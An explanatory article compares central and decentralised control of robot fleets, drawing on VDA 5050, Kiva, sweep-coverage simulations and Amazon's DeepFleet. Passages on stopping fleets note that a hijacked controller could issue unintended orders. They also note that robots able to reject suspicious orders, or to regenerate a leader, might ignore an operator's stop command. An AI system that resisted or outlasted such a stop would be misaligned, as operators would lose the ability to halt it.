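# Robots coordinated through a central computer, and the risks when many AI agents act together

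## How a central computer coordinates robots

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a task or a workplace. Car plants use robots to weld and paint, warehouses use them to fetch goods, and rescue teams use them to search places too dangerous for people. A common way to keep the robots from colliding, duplicating work or standing idle is to connect them all to one computer, the central controller, which receives reports from every robot and sends back instructions. A group run by one operator, such as a company's warehouse carts or driverless cars, is called a fleet.

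A central computer that tracks every robot's position can plan for all of them together. But every robot then depends on that computer and on the network connecting them. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure, because the whole system stops if it fails.

### From guided carts to cloud robotics

Automated guided vehicles have worked in warehouses since the 1950s, mostly hauling very heavy things such as engine blocks and rolls of uncut paper, according to *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* by Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008). Cheap wireless links, computing power and robot parts later made smaller vehicles affordable. The three men worked for Kiva Systems, whose robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker.

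Networked robots also grew out of teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine from a distance, according to the handbook chapter *Networked Robots*. By 2001 the field was large enough for the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, to set up a technical committee on it, according to *ElasticROS* (2022). James Kuffner, a Carnegie Mellon professor then working at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. *Robotics Evolution* (2019) reports his argument that a robot could pass heavy computing to remote servers and so need only a smaller on-board computer that uses less power.

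The other attraction of a central computer was that robots could share what they learned. Goldberg and Kehoe (2013), in *Cloud Robotics and Automation*, describe a system in which a robot photographs an object and sends the picture to a server, which returns a list of candidate objects with ways to grip each one. The robot tries a grip and sends the result back to the server, which can use it to improve later attempts. The RoboEarth project aimed to do the same for maps and whole tasks.

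Cloud robotics and central coordination overlap, but they aren't the same. *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* counts any robot that relies on data or code from a network as a cloud robot, including a lone kitchen robot that looks up how to hold a cup and isn't coordinated with any other robot. But if ten thousand of these robots use the same server, one fault there can disable them all. This is a shared failure, a fault that affects many robots at once because they depend on the same thing, and it can happen to robots that never work together.

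### The report-and-instruct cycle

A central computer coordinates robots in a repeating loop. The robots report to the controller, which updates its record of the whole group, decides what each robot should do, and sends instructions. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually known as VDA 5050, is a public document that describes this loop in detail. VDA, the German car industry's association, wrote it with its counterpart for machinery makers so that one controller could run robots from different manufacturers. Adopting it is voluntary.

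Before the robots start, the operator enters the routes, the loading stations, the charging points and the size of each robot. Each robot then sends a status message whenever something relevant changes, for instance when it passes a point on its route, picks up a load or runs into an error. It must report at least every 30 seconds, even if nothing changes. The version of this message for ROS, a free set of software tools that many robot builders use, is called *VDA5050State*. It lists the current order, the last point the robot reached, whether the robot is driving, and its battery charge in percent. The fuller VDA message can also include the robot's position, its load and any faults.

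The controller uses these reports to maintain an overall picture that no single robot has. It assigns transport jobs, calculates routes, clears blockages and operates doors and lifts. It also manages batteries, and can interrupt a delivery to send a robot to charge.

An instruction is a list of points and the stretches between them. VDA divides the list in two. The "base" is the part of the route that the controller has released for the robot to drive. The "horizon" is the part that the controller has planned but not yet released. In the document's example, a robot gets a route through points f, d, g, b and h, with only the first three released. While it is driving, an update arrives that starts from g, releases b and h, and adds point i to the plan. If the update is late, the robot stops at g and waits.

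The route is split this way because messages travel by radio and some get lost. The controller can keep rewriting the horizon, but it can't take back the base, the released part of the route, because it can't be sure the robot hasn't already driven it. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with 15 metres of released route will keep going for ten seconds after its link fails, and then halt. A longer base allows smoother driving through short dropouts, but it also lengthens the stretch of route that the controller can't change.

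### Central, decentralised and hybrid control

Under purely central control, the controller decides what every robot does. Under decentralised control, each robot makes its own decisions using what it senses and information from nearby robots. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, gives the usual case for decentralised control. A single controller must communicate with every robot, so its load grows with the fleet, whereas a robot that communicates only with its neighbours has about the same load in a group of ten or a thousand. A decentralised system also has no single machine whose loss stops all the robots. These are design arguments rather than measurements, but they explain why researchers keep returning to decentralised control.

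Decentralised control is useful for drones that explore unknown buildings. A central server can divide the building among them, but walls block the signal and drones fly out of range. Zhou, Xu and Shen (2022) also point out in *RACER* that the robots cannot continue exploring if the server fails. Their drones carry all the necessary computing on board. When two drones come close enough to communicate, they split the unexplored space between them, and each may later split its share again with another neighbour. This still requires communication, but less than central control does. Earlier schemes in which robots bid for tasks in an auction often required several robots to stay connected at once, which a bad network prevents.

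Hybrid control lies in between. A central computer sets goals or routes, and each robot handles immediate matters such as avoiding obstacles. VDA 5050 allows for this with "corridors". The controller sets a line for the robot to follow and a margin on either side, and the robot may leave the line to get round an obstacle if it stays within the margin. For some corridors, it must request permission first. If that permission expires during the manoeuvre, the robot returns to the line or stops, whichever the controller specified in advance.

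Kiva divided the work between the central computer and the robots differently. A central program, the Job Manager, received customers' orders and matched them with robots, shelves and workers. Each robot's software agent then planned its own path across the floor and, if several workers needed the same shelves, chose which worker to visit first. Wurman and colleagues claim that the system has no single point of failure, since one broken robot doesn't stop work across the floor the way a broken conveyor does. That is reasonable for the robots, but harder to accept for the Job Manager. They say that every program must cope with the failure of the others it communicates with, but if the Job Manager went down and stayed down, the robots would presumably finish the work they had and then have nothing to do.

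### Two robots, two loads

A small example shows how coordination can help. Two robots stand on a straight track, one at 0 metres and the other at 3 metres. Loads lie at 4 and 9 metres. Each robot moves at 1 metre per second, carries one load, and can pass the other.

Suppose each robot heads for the nearest load, which for both is the one at 4 metres. The robot that started at 3 metres gets there after one second. The other has to continue to the second load at 9 metres, which it reaches nine seconds after the start. A controller that plans for both robots together would instead send the robot at 3 metres past the near load to the far one, and leave the near load for the robot behind.

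| Assignment | Load at 4 m reached after | Load at 9 m reached after | Distance driven in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot goes for the nearest load | 1 s | 9 s | 10 m |
| Joint assignment | 4 s | 6 s | 10 m |

Joint assignment finishes the job in six seconds instead of nine. The total distance is the same, and the average time to reach a load is still five seconds. Joint assignment is therefore better here only if the goal is to reach the last load sooner. If the near load were urgent medicine, the "selfish" version would be better. A person has to choose the measure a controller uses to compare plans.

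It is also not enough for the robots to announce their intentions. If the robot at 3 metres broadcasts at the start that it is taking the near load, the other sets off for the far one straight away but still needs nine seconds. Announcements do help in a different layout, where the second load is 5 metres behind the starting line instead of 9 metres ahead of it. Without an announcement, the robot at 0 metres will drive 4 metres forward to an empty spot and then 9 metres back, reaching its load after 13 seconds. If it had known of the other robot's claim, it would have turned round at once and needed only five. Zhou and colleagues describe the same weakness in the first decentralised exploration system, where robots shared their maps but each moved to the closest unexplored edge, so more than one could end up in the same place.

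A central computer doesn't guarantee the better assignment either. One of the simplest central methods they review picks robot-and-target pairs greedily, by distance and by how much new information the target promises. If the method used distance alone on the original track, it would first pair the robot at 3 metres with the load at 4 metres, since they are only a metre apart, and the job would again take nine seconds. Comparing whole assignments saves the three seconds, and two robots in radio contact could do that between themselves.

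Two robots can be assigned to two loads in two ways, but ten robots can be assigned to ten loads in 3,628,800 ways. Mathematicians have methods that find the best assignment without trying them all, but Kiva's engineers judged it impractical to calculate one best plan for a whole warehouse. Orders arrived all day, and priorities changed with the truck schedule. There could be tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of possible storage bins, the robots got in each other's way, and people at the stations worked at unpredictable speeds. The Kiva software therefore used rules of thumb, such as favouring shelves that were close by and held several of the products an order needed.

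### Links and delays

One argument for a central controller is that it needs fewer connections. Connecting 100 robots to a controller takes 100 links, while connecting every robot directly to every other takes 4,950. The second arrangement is called a complete graph, and it needs n(n − 1)/2 links for n robots. With 200 robots, the controller needs 200 links and the complete graph needs 19,900.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of central control, since hardly anyone who favours decentralised control wants every pair of robots to communicate. If each of the 100 robots keeps in touch with six neighbours, they need only 300 links. In the central arrangement, all 100 links end at the same machine. Under VDA's 30-second rule, 100 idle robots still send it at least 200 messages a minute. Busy robots send far more, because they also report every point they pass and every load they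 lift.

Messages also take time to travel. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. If its report takes that long to reach the controller, the position in it is already 15 centimetres out of date. If the reply takes just as long, the robot has moved 30 centimetres by the time it receives the reply, and two robots driving towards each other are 60 centimetres closer. These figures leave out the distance the robots cover while the controller calculates and while they brake.

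An error of 15 centimetres hardly matters when choosing which robot should fetch a shelf, but it matters a great deal if a person steps out from behind that shelf. Collision avoidance therefore usually stays on the robot, where only a few centimetres of wire separate the sensor from the brakes. The problem is worse when the central computer is far away. *Fog Robotics*, a research group's page, lists longer delays, irregular timing and limited bandwidth among the problems for robots that rely on distant data centres, and proposes splitting storage and computing between those centres and machines near the robots. In 2013, Goldberg and Kehoe noted that cloud computing was difficult to use for real-time tasks, and suggested using it for tasks that can wait, such as tidying a room or working out in advance how to grip objects.

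### Who coordinates, who chose the purpose, who can stop it

Control of a robot fleet involves three separate questions: who coordinates the robots, who chose their purpose, and who can stop them. People conflate these when a fleet goes wrong and they ask who was in control.

Kiva's Job Manager coordinated the work toward goals that people had set. Customers' orders determined what had to move. The engineers had set the wider aim of keeping the workers at the stations busy with as little equipment, space and stock as possible, and the software compared options by their cost to the warehouse owner. People could also control where the robots drove. When an electrician had to drive a lifting platform onto the floor of one warehouse, staff blocked off the area in the software and the robots went round it.

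Stopping a fleet can be difficult. Under VDA 5050, only the controller can cancel an order, and a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next point where it can halt. The network sends the cancellation once and doesn't check that it arrived, an approach known as "best effort", and VDA itself calls the procedure unreliable for this reason. The robot does report back on the cancellation, so the controller can see which robots have responded. A person standing next to a robot has better options, such as pressing a pause button or switching it to manual mode, in which the robot drops its order and the controller isn't allowed to send a new one. These options work well for one robot in a hall but are not much use for several hundred vehicles spread across a city.

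Human oversight means that people can tell what a system is doing and can correct or stop it in time. VDA 5050 provides some of what this requires, but it expressly leaves out cybersecurity, safety requirements and the question of which company is responsible for what. An intruder who took over the controller could therefore send the robots valid orders for a purpose the operator never chose, and the operator might no longer be able to cancel them.

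AI agents are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, in software or through a robot. A group of agents may have no controller to take over. Agents that can message each other can divide up work among themselves, much as the drones divide up a building, but the drones' designers decided in advance what the drones would negotiate about.

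## A simulation that compares central and local control

Robot engineers usually expect central control to be faster, and decentralised control to cope better with broken robots and large groups. Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024) tested both expectations on a single task in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*. They posted the study in August 2024, and a peer-reviewed version (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the journal *Artificial Life and Robotics* in December 2025. Central control was faster, as expected. Surprisingly, it also did about as well as decentralised control when robots broke down, at least if both had the same amount of time.

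The task was sweep coverage, in which moving robots have to visit every part of an area, as they would to search a site or monitor a field. The researchers divided a simulated arena of 4 by 4 metres into 256 cells. Small wheeled robots had to visit every cell and, ideally, spend the same time in each. Between 100 and 300 small blocks were scattered around the arena as obstacles. The robots drove at about 7 centimetres per second, could detect a block only from 3 to 5 centimetres away, and could not work out their own position.

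### Five arrangements

The least central arrangement was a random walk. Each robot drove straight until it reached the edge of the arena, then turned in a random direction and drove on, without contact with the others. In the second arrangement, the robots wandered the same way, but drones hovered above them as beacons. Whenever a drone had more than a quarter of the robots in view, it sent them a message to move away.

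The other three arrangements gave the robots a path. In the hybrid formation, three drones each saw part of the arena, and one of them led. They kept the ground robots in a line and swept the line back and forth, the way people mow a lawn. The centralised formation made the same sweep with a single drone that saw the whole arena and sent instructions to every robot. In the predetermined arrangement, the researchers divided the arena into lanes and planned each robot's path beforehand, and a drone kept each robot on it. In all three, the ground robots still avoided the blocks by themselves, so no arrangement was purely central.

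The researchers ran each arrangement 50 times in each of eight setups, for a total of 2,000 runs. The setups covered three numbers of obstacles, two other group sizes and three levels of robot failure. Runs with a planned sweep ended when the sweep was complete. Wandering robots have no set finishing point, so the researchers stopped those runs once no robot had found a new cell for a set time. This difference in stopping rules matters a lot when robots fail.

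### Results with eight robots

With eight robots, the three more centralised arrangements covered 99.9 to 100% of the cells on average. The random walk covered 92.3% and the beacon arrangement 91.5%. These two also took about twice as long, at 7,700 to 7,800 time steps, compared with 4,101 for the two formations and 3,633 for the predetermined paths. Planning the paths in advance helped most in an open arena. With 100 blocks, the robots on predetermined paths finished 17% sooner than the formations, but with 300 blocks they finished only 6% sooner.

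The researchers also scored how evenly the robots spread their time. They added up the differences between the time spent in each cell and the time spent in the median cell, divided the sum by the number of visited cells, and took the negative square root, so a perfect score is zero. The predetermined robots scored −3.5, the formations −6.1 and −6.6, and the two wandering groups about −12.

The hybrid formation did almost as well as the centralised one, although none of its drones could see the whole arena. Their equal times are weak evidence of this, since both formations flew the same sweep at the same speed. On this task, a complete view added little once the robots moved in a coordinated line. *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm* (2025) reports a similar result for planning robots' paths. Its hierarchical method succeeded about as often as a central planner and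 computed plans about as quickly as decentralised planners.

The simulation tested two weak forms of decentralised control, though. Adding beacons did not improve on random wandering, perhaps because the robots only moved away from them and never used them to find unvisited areas. Jamshidpey and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which robots parked themselves as temporary beacons to guide the others and reached 99.7% coverage. Neither wandering group could share a map and divide up the unexplored space, as the drones in *RACER* do. The predetermined robots started from ideal positions under a drone that knew the arena's full layout apart from the blocks, and the measured time excluded getting them into position. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much information each group had, as well as who made the decisions.

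### Larger groups

The researchers tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 robots among 100 blocks. Adding robots increased coverage more in the decentralised groups. Under the random walk, coverage rose from 81.6% with 4 robots to 93.5% with 8 and 97.7% with 16, while the more centralised groups already covered everything with 4.

However, the random walk's disadvantage in time grew with the number of robots. It took 22% longer than the formations with four robots and more than three times as long with 16 (5,355 steps against 1,702). As the groups grew, the formations also spread their time more evenly, while the robots on a random walk spread theirs less evenly. This suggests that the additional random walkers mostly went over ground that others had already covered.

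The arena stayed the same size, so 16 robots were also four times as crowded as four, and crowding is especially bad for robots that wander at random. One supervisor can easily handle 16 robots. The researchers didn't test communication or computing bottlenecks, which they think could hurt the centralised groups at sizes such as 500 robots. The simulation therefore doesn't test Bernard's argument that a controller's load grows with the fleet.

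### When robots break down

For the failure tests, the researchers disabled two, four or six of the eight robots at time step 400 and left them where they stopped. The table gives the average share of cells covered by the end of each run, and how long the runs with four failures took.

| Arrangement | No failures | 2 fail | 4 fail | 6 fail | Time steps with 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 93.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 60.6% | 9,275 |
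| Decentralised with beacons | 92.4% | 88.8% | 80.5% | 53.6% | 8,901 |
| Hybrid formation | 100% | 81.0% | 61.7% | 41.8% | 4,101 |
| Centralised formation | 100% | 81.0% | 61.7% | 41.9% | 4,101 |
| Predetermined | 100% | 79.4% | 58.6% | 38.1% | 3,360 |

With half the robots lost, the decentralised groups ended with about 80% coverage and the others with about 60%, which seems to fit the fault tolerance that engineers expect. The wandering robots took up to three times as long to reach their final coverage, however. When the researchers compared all five arrangements after the same elapsed time, the more centralised groups covered as much or more, except at moments when the hybrid formation fell below the wandering robots. With six failures, all five did equally well.

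The fair comparison depends on the job. Coverage at a given moment matters if the robots are searching rubble for a survivor or have battery for only one sweep, while final coverage matters if they can keep going all night.

Coverage stopped near 60% because the drones never changed the plan. Each robot had its own lane, and four of the eight robots failed about 12% of the way through the run. The four finished lanes make up 50% of the arena, and 12% of the other four adds 6%, for a total of 56%, close to the 58.6% in the simulation. The supervising drone could see the whole arena but had no instructions for sending the surviving robots to the unfinished lanes. If it had, they would have needed roughly another 3,000 steps, or about 6,400 in all, and would have covered nearly everything well before the random walkers stopped at 82%. This estimate ignores the drive between lanes and the dead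 robots in the way. Jamshidpey and colleagues also expect that replanning would have helped substantially.

In another simulation, from *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), drones search for a target, and when one fails, its neighbours bid for the sectors it leaves behind. Eight drones found the target in 99% of 100 trials without a failure, 97% with one failure and 93% with two. However, the search took 38% longer on average with one failure and 71% longer with two.

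*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) simulates drones that must fill the positions of a picture in the air. Each drone claims a position and keeps renewing the claim, which its neighbours pass on. A crashed drone stops renewing its claim, so the claim fades and the position becomes free again. The other drones can therefore replan without learning that one has failed. They also favour the positions that matter most to the picture, so gaps end up in the least important places. At normal difficulty, the swarm restored the picture in 96 to 100% of runs after half the drones had vanished. A central planner with perfect information was still faster, but that planner never broke down in the simulation.

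*Learning to crawl* (2025) describes a second exception to the expectation that distributed control handles failures better. When a random sucker failed, a simulated crawler with 12 suckers lost less than 10% of its performance under central control and about 20% under distributed control. This is probably because central control uses the state of the whole body, so one failed part distorts that information less. As in the first case, though, only a part failed and the controller kept working.

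### When the leader breaks down

Jamshidpey and colleagues tested the loss of a worker but not the loss of the controller, because their supervising drones never failed. They acknowledge this gap and add that every arrangement except the random walk would be vulnerable to such a failure.

One answer is to make the leader replaceable. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, developed the system behind the hybrid formation, and several of them also worked on the coverage study. Each robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one and carries a plan of the group it should build. When two robots meet, each tries to recruit the other, and the one that accepts gives up its leadership. As groups merge, they form a hierarchy. Sensor readings pass up to the brain and instructions pass down, and each robot communicates only with those directly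 above and below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same structure and goals.

The team tested this on real robots by shutting down a leader by remote control, and another robot in the group replaced it immediately. In a simulation with 65 robots, they gave every robot, including the brain, either a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of failing. In all 100 runs, the robots that still worked and weren't stuck regrouped and carried on. They also cut off all communication for up to 30 seconds, and did the same with vision in separate runs. The group re-formed every time and never left more than three robots behind.

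When one of the real drones failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the rest. Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always assembled in the time allowed, but groups of 220 to 250 failed to do so in about a fifth of the runs. A replaceable leader deals with the single point of failure, but very large groups are still difficult to run.

These leaders also failed by stopping, which is easier to deal with than a leader that keeps working but sends out wrong information. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) point out that swarms tolerate the complete failure of a robot much better than a partial one, because bad information spreads. They gave each robot a second path to the leader. A robot compares the information from both paths, and if the two disagree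 in a way that suggests a fault, it switches to the backup until the fault clears. This protected formations of 20 robots from bad links between the leader and the robots, but the method assumes that the leader itself is sound. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a failed run in which a central coordinator's mistaken belief spread to an entire robot team.

A replaceable leader also makes a group harder to stop. Under VDA 5050, robots halt at the end of their released route if the controller goes down, but in Zhu and colleagues' system, shutting down the brain produces a new one with the same goals. Operators would need a stop command that every robot obeys, whichever one is leading.

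### When the network breaks

Even in 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find studies that disable a centralised group's controller and then compare the group's performance with that of a decentralised one. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) compares central and decentralised planners, but states that its evaluation leaves out the advantage decentralised planners have if a controller fails. Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, designed a drone swarm that keeps following its last instructions if the supervising "mothership" disappears, but their experiments only tested the removal of an ordinary drone.

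*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests broken networks more thoroughly. It compares six decentralised methods for dividing up tasks under perfect communication and 24 kinds of bad communication, with random losses, bursts of losses and signals that weakened with distance. In the main tests, four robots had to visit ten targets. When the robots had to agree on the whole division before setting off, two methods held up in every condition, but three others could no longer reliably produce a usable or stable division as the network got worse. When the robots could keep revising the division on the way, one of those three did best under bad communication, in that the longest route any robot travelled was shorter than with the other five methods. Agreeing in advance apparently matters less if robots can revise the division later.

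Decentralised control therefore also depends on the network, and a bad network harms some methods more than others. Lott and Honary included no central controller for comparison. They also exempted collision-prevention messages from loss, so their results don't show whether the robots would have stayed safe on a bad network.

Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, approach the problem from the opposite direction to Zhu and colleagues. Their robots start under a central planner and switch to local rules when central control becomes too burdensome or risky, for instance because the network fails or someone has hijacked the planner. The switch can be partial, so that robots in a congested corner of a warehouse coordinate locally while the planner runs the rest. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) uses a similar switch that depends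 on which robots can still communicate.

Zhou and Hunt's rule compares the drawbacks of staying under central control with those of leaving it, including the work of bringing the robots' information back together afterwards. Separate thresholds for leaving and returning keep the robots from switching back and forth. Zhou and Hunt note that the rule doesn't settle who makes the comparison. A planner that has crashed or been hijacked can't be relied on to order the switch, so at least some of the robots must be able to make it themselves. But robots that can reject a planner's orders as suspicious may also reject a genuine order from their operator, including an order to stop.

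## Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon bought Kiva Systems in 2012, when Kiva's average customer used about 250 robots. In June 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a warehouse in Japan, and that its fleet worked at more than 300 sites. On the same day, it introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models for coordinating the robots' movements, and said DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

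Each warehouse floor is a separate traffic problem, so no single computer has to steer a million robots. But one floor can hold a thousand robots or more, compared with 16 in the largest group that Jamshidpey and colleagues simulated. On a floor that crowded, the robots' main difficulty is getting past each other.

### From an order to a route

Amazon Science's article *Watch Amazon's mobile robots in action* (2022) describes a typical fulfilment centre, a warehouse where workers pick the items for customers' orders. It has 4,000 or more robots and four floors, each the size of several football fields. Shelving units that Amazon calls pods stand in the middle of each floor, and the workers stand at stations around the edge. The robots bring the pods to the stations, as Kiva's did.

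A cloud-based system chooses a pod for each item and decides which orders to process together. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers*, a 2023 paper on Amazon's picking software, describes the system as selecting a specific unit of a product on a specific pod. If a worker can take several items from one pod, the robots make fewer trips and the floor is less crowded. Once a robot has picked up the pod, the system plans the robot's route. In sorting centres, around a thousand robots carry single packages to several hundred chutes, each for a different group of postcodes.

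*DEEPFLEET* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025) represents the warehouse floor as a directed graph. Each vertex is a place where a robot can be, and each edge is a permitted move between two places, which can be one-way. The central controller assigns a robot to collect an object at one vertex and unload it at another. The robot's state at any moment consists of its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying something. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

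The robots also stop on their own when they sense an unexpected problem, so control is hybrid, though the central computer makes most of the decisions.

### Congestion and deadlock

More robots can carry more pods, but only up to a point. Joey Durham, a research manager at Amazon Robotics, told Amazon Science that the company first expected a fulfilment centre to need more than 8,000 robots, which would not have fitted. On storage floors, the rows of pods leave the robots little room to drive. On sorting floors, a sudden rush of packages for a few chutes can cause a traffic jam.

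In a deadlock, robots block each other, and waiting doesn't help. Two robots that meet head-on in a lane one robot wide are deadlocked unless one backs up. One-way lanes prevent head-on meetings, but four robots going round a block can still get stuck if each is waiting for the space the next one occupies.

*Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, a 2023 simulation study, found that congestion can set in suddenly. As more robots per hour headed for a packing station, throughput at first rose in proportion. Beyond a certain rate, the warehouse jammed and throughput fell almost to zero. At some rates in between, some runs performed at their best while others jammed completely. A manager therefore can't tell from high throughput alone whether a floor has spare capacity.

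Agaskar and colleagues measure congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots:

congestion delay = (actual travel time − free-flow time) / actual travel time

Free-flow time is how long the same journeys would take if the robots could drive through each other. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 in free flow, the congestion delay is 20%. If a trip takes twice as long as in free flow, the delay is 50%.

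A planner that ignores congestion will overestimate throughput. *Robotic warehousing operations*, a computational study from 2024, compared such a planner with one that limited the traffic through each crossing. In a large test case with tight limits, the first planner's schedule had a forecast throughput of 287, which fell to 230 once the researchers accounted for congestion. The second schedule's forecast throughput was 258 and it achieved 256, with delays of 37 seconds instead of 102. The study reports a loss of 17 to 28% from ignoring congestion. In this test case, the loss was 20% measured against the first schedule's own forecast, but only about 10% measured against what the second schedule achieved.

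### Finding paths for many robots

Computer scientists call the underlying problem multi-agent path finding. The planner has to find a route and a timetable for every robot so that no two robots are in the same place at the same time or try to swap places.

For example, a lane might have five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a bay beside cell 4 where one robot can pull in. Robot A is in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B is in cell 5 and has to reach cell 1. Each can move one cell per step or wait, and can enter a cell as another robot leaves it.

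The simplest method is to plan the robots' routes one at a time, in order of priority. If the planner starts with A, A gets the direct route, which takes four steps. The planner then has to fit B around A's timetable, so B pulls into the bay, lets A pass and reaches cell 1 at step 7. But if the planner starts with B, B gets the direct route, A can't reach the bay before meeting B, and the planner finds no route for A.

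If the bay is beside cell 3 instead, the method fails in either order. Whichever robot goes first drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at step 2, before the other can get into the bay. A solution does exist, but the robot with priority has to wait for one step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A is in cell | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B is in cell | 5 | 4 | 3 | bay | 3 | 2 | 1 |

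To find this plan, the planner has to consider both robots together. One method, conflict-based search, starts with the shortest route for each robot on its own. In this example, those routes would put both robots in cell 3 at step 2, so the search creates two versions of the plan, one that bars A from the cell at that step and one that bars B. In each version, it replans the barred robot's route. If the robots still collide, it splits that version again. Because the search always continues with the version that has the shortest total travel time, the first plan it finds without collisions is also the best one by that measure.

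Every split can double the number of versions, so 20 collisions can produce about a million. Checking every combination of moves takes even more computation. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, two robots have 25 combinations for a single step, ten have almost 10 million, and a hundred have a number with 70 digits. Engineers put up with the failures of planning by priority because it needs only one search per robot.

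A timetable also works only if the robots keep to it. In the example, A will run into B if B reaches the bay a step late. *Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications*, a 2019 paper on warehouse traffic, points out that nobody can accurately predict how long robots will take to load, drive and wait at stations. Its planner instead adds a penalty to busy stretches of the floor, so that robots spread out over quieter routes.

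According to the 2022 article, even the best joint planners were too slow for the thousand or more robots in an Amazon building. Amazon was therefore working on a compromise that combined fast planning for single robots with some coordination between them. Its software set general traffic rules and considered when a robot might break them to take a short cut. It also kept revising the current plan instead of starting again. Durham said reacting to changes on the floor mattered more to Amazon than a perfect schedule.

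These plans come from computers in the cloud, so a fault there could presumably stop robots throughout a building. Amazon's article doesn't explain what the robots would do in that case.

### What DeepFleet predicts

Even when a planner can't work out the best routes for all the robots, predicting where traffic will be heavy may help. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes an earlier attempt to do this. At the time, the path planner in Amazon's warehouses planned each robot's path without considering the others. Researchers trained a model to predict delays at each point on the floor over the next 60 seconds, roughly the time a robot needs for a typical path. In simulations of sorting centres, planners that used these predictions raised throughput by 4.4%. The model's errors in estimating travel times were also 30 to 40% smaller than those of Amazon's existing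 methods.

DeepFleet applies the idea on a larger scale. Amazon knows which rules its robots follow, so it could in principle simulate them. But according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* (August 2025), simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power. A trained model can estimate future traffic much faster. DeepFleet's models learn by predicting what robots will do next, much as chatbots learn by predicting the next word in a text. Amazon hopes the models can later learn other tasks, such as choosing routes.

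The training data came from Amazon's own fulfilment and sorting centres and included the robots' positions, goals and interactions. Agaskar and colleagues tried four designs:

- The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its recent history and its surroundings, which include the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest points on the floor and the 100 nearest objects.
- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but can use information about every other robot and the whole floor.
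- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture, much as a video model does.
- The graph-floor model uses the floor's graph. It takes in the whole floor, but passes information along the edges from each location to its neighbours.

The team tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of the training. Each model predicted the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead, using its own earlier predictions to make later ones. The team then compared the predictions with what the robots did. Lower numbers are better in all four error columns.

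| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.2% |

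Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a measure of its size. Position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after the researchers shift the timing to align them as closely as possible. Timing error is the error in predicting when robots load and unload.

The last column shows relative error. If robots lost 20% of their time to congestion, an error of 3.4% would mean a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The image-floor model's error, if it were an overestimate, would mean a prediction of 57%. The robots in that model's predictions also made large jumps from one second to the next.

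The robot-centric model did best on everything except timing, where the much larger robot-floor model did best. The robot-centric model's predicted paths were still off by nearly nine metres on average. That would be too inaccurate to prevent collisions, but it may be good enough to forecast how busy an area will be.

### Why a local view worked better

The robot-centric model had about a ninth as many parameters as the robot-floor model but outperformed it on three of the four measures. The graph-floor model came second on position with only 13 million parameters. Agaskar and colleagues conclude that giving every robot complete information about the floor uses a model's capacity inefficiently.

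This makes sense because a robot's next move depends mostly on its goal and on what is directly around it. A jam at the far end of the floor affects it only after the queue has grown back towards it, one robot at a time. A model that repeatedly predicts every robot's next move can reproduce that chain without using the whole floor to predict any one robot's move. A model that gets the whole floor for each robot has to learn that most of this information is irrelevant.

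The robot-centric model also describes everything relative to the robot, so identical crossings look the same wherever they are on the floor and whichever way they face. The model can therefore use what it learns at one crossing at thousands of others.

But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The robot-floor model had about a seventh as much training data as the robot-centric one. The two more successful designs also recorded each robot's movements as they happened, while the other two used snapshots at regular intervals. The researchers chose model sizes to suit their hardware, and acknowledge that this makes direct comparison difficult. They could have tested the explanation better by training one design with several neighbourhood sizes and the same amount of data.

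The finding is also about prediction, and all four models learned from robots that a central controller was already directing. It therefore doesn't show that robots would work better if they made their own decisions.

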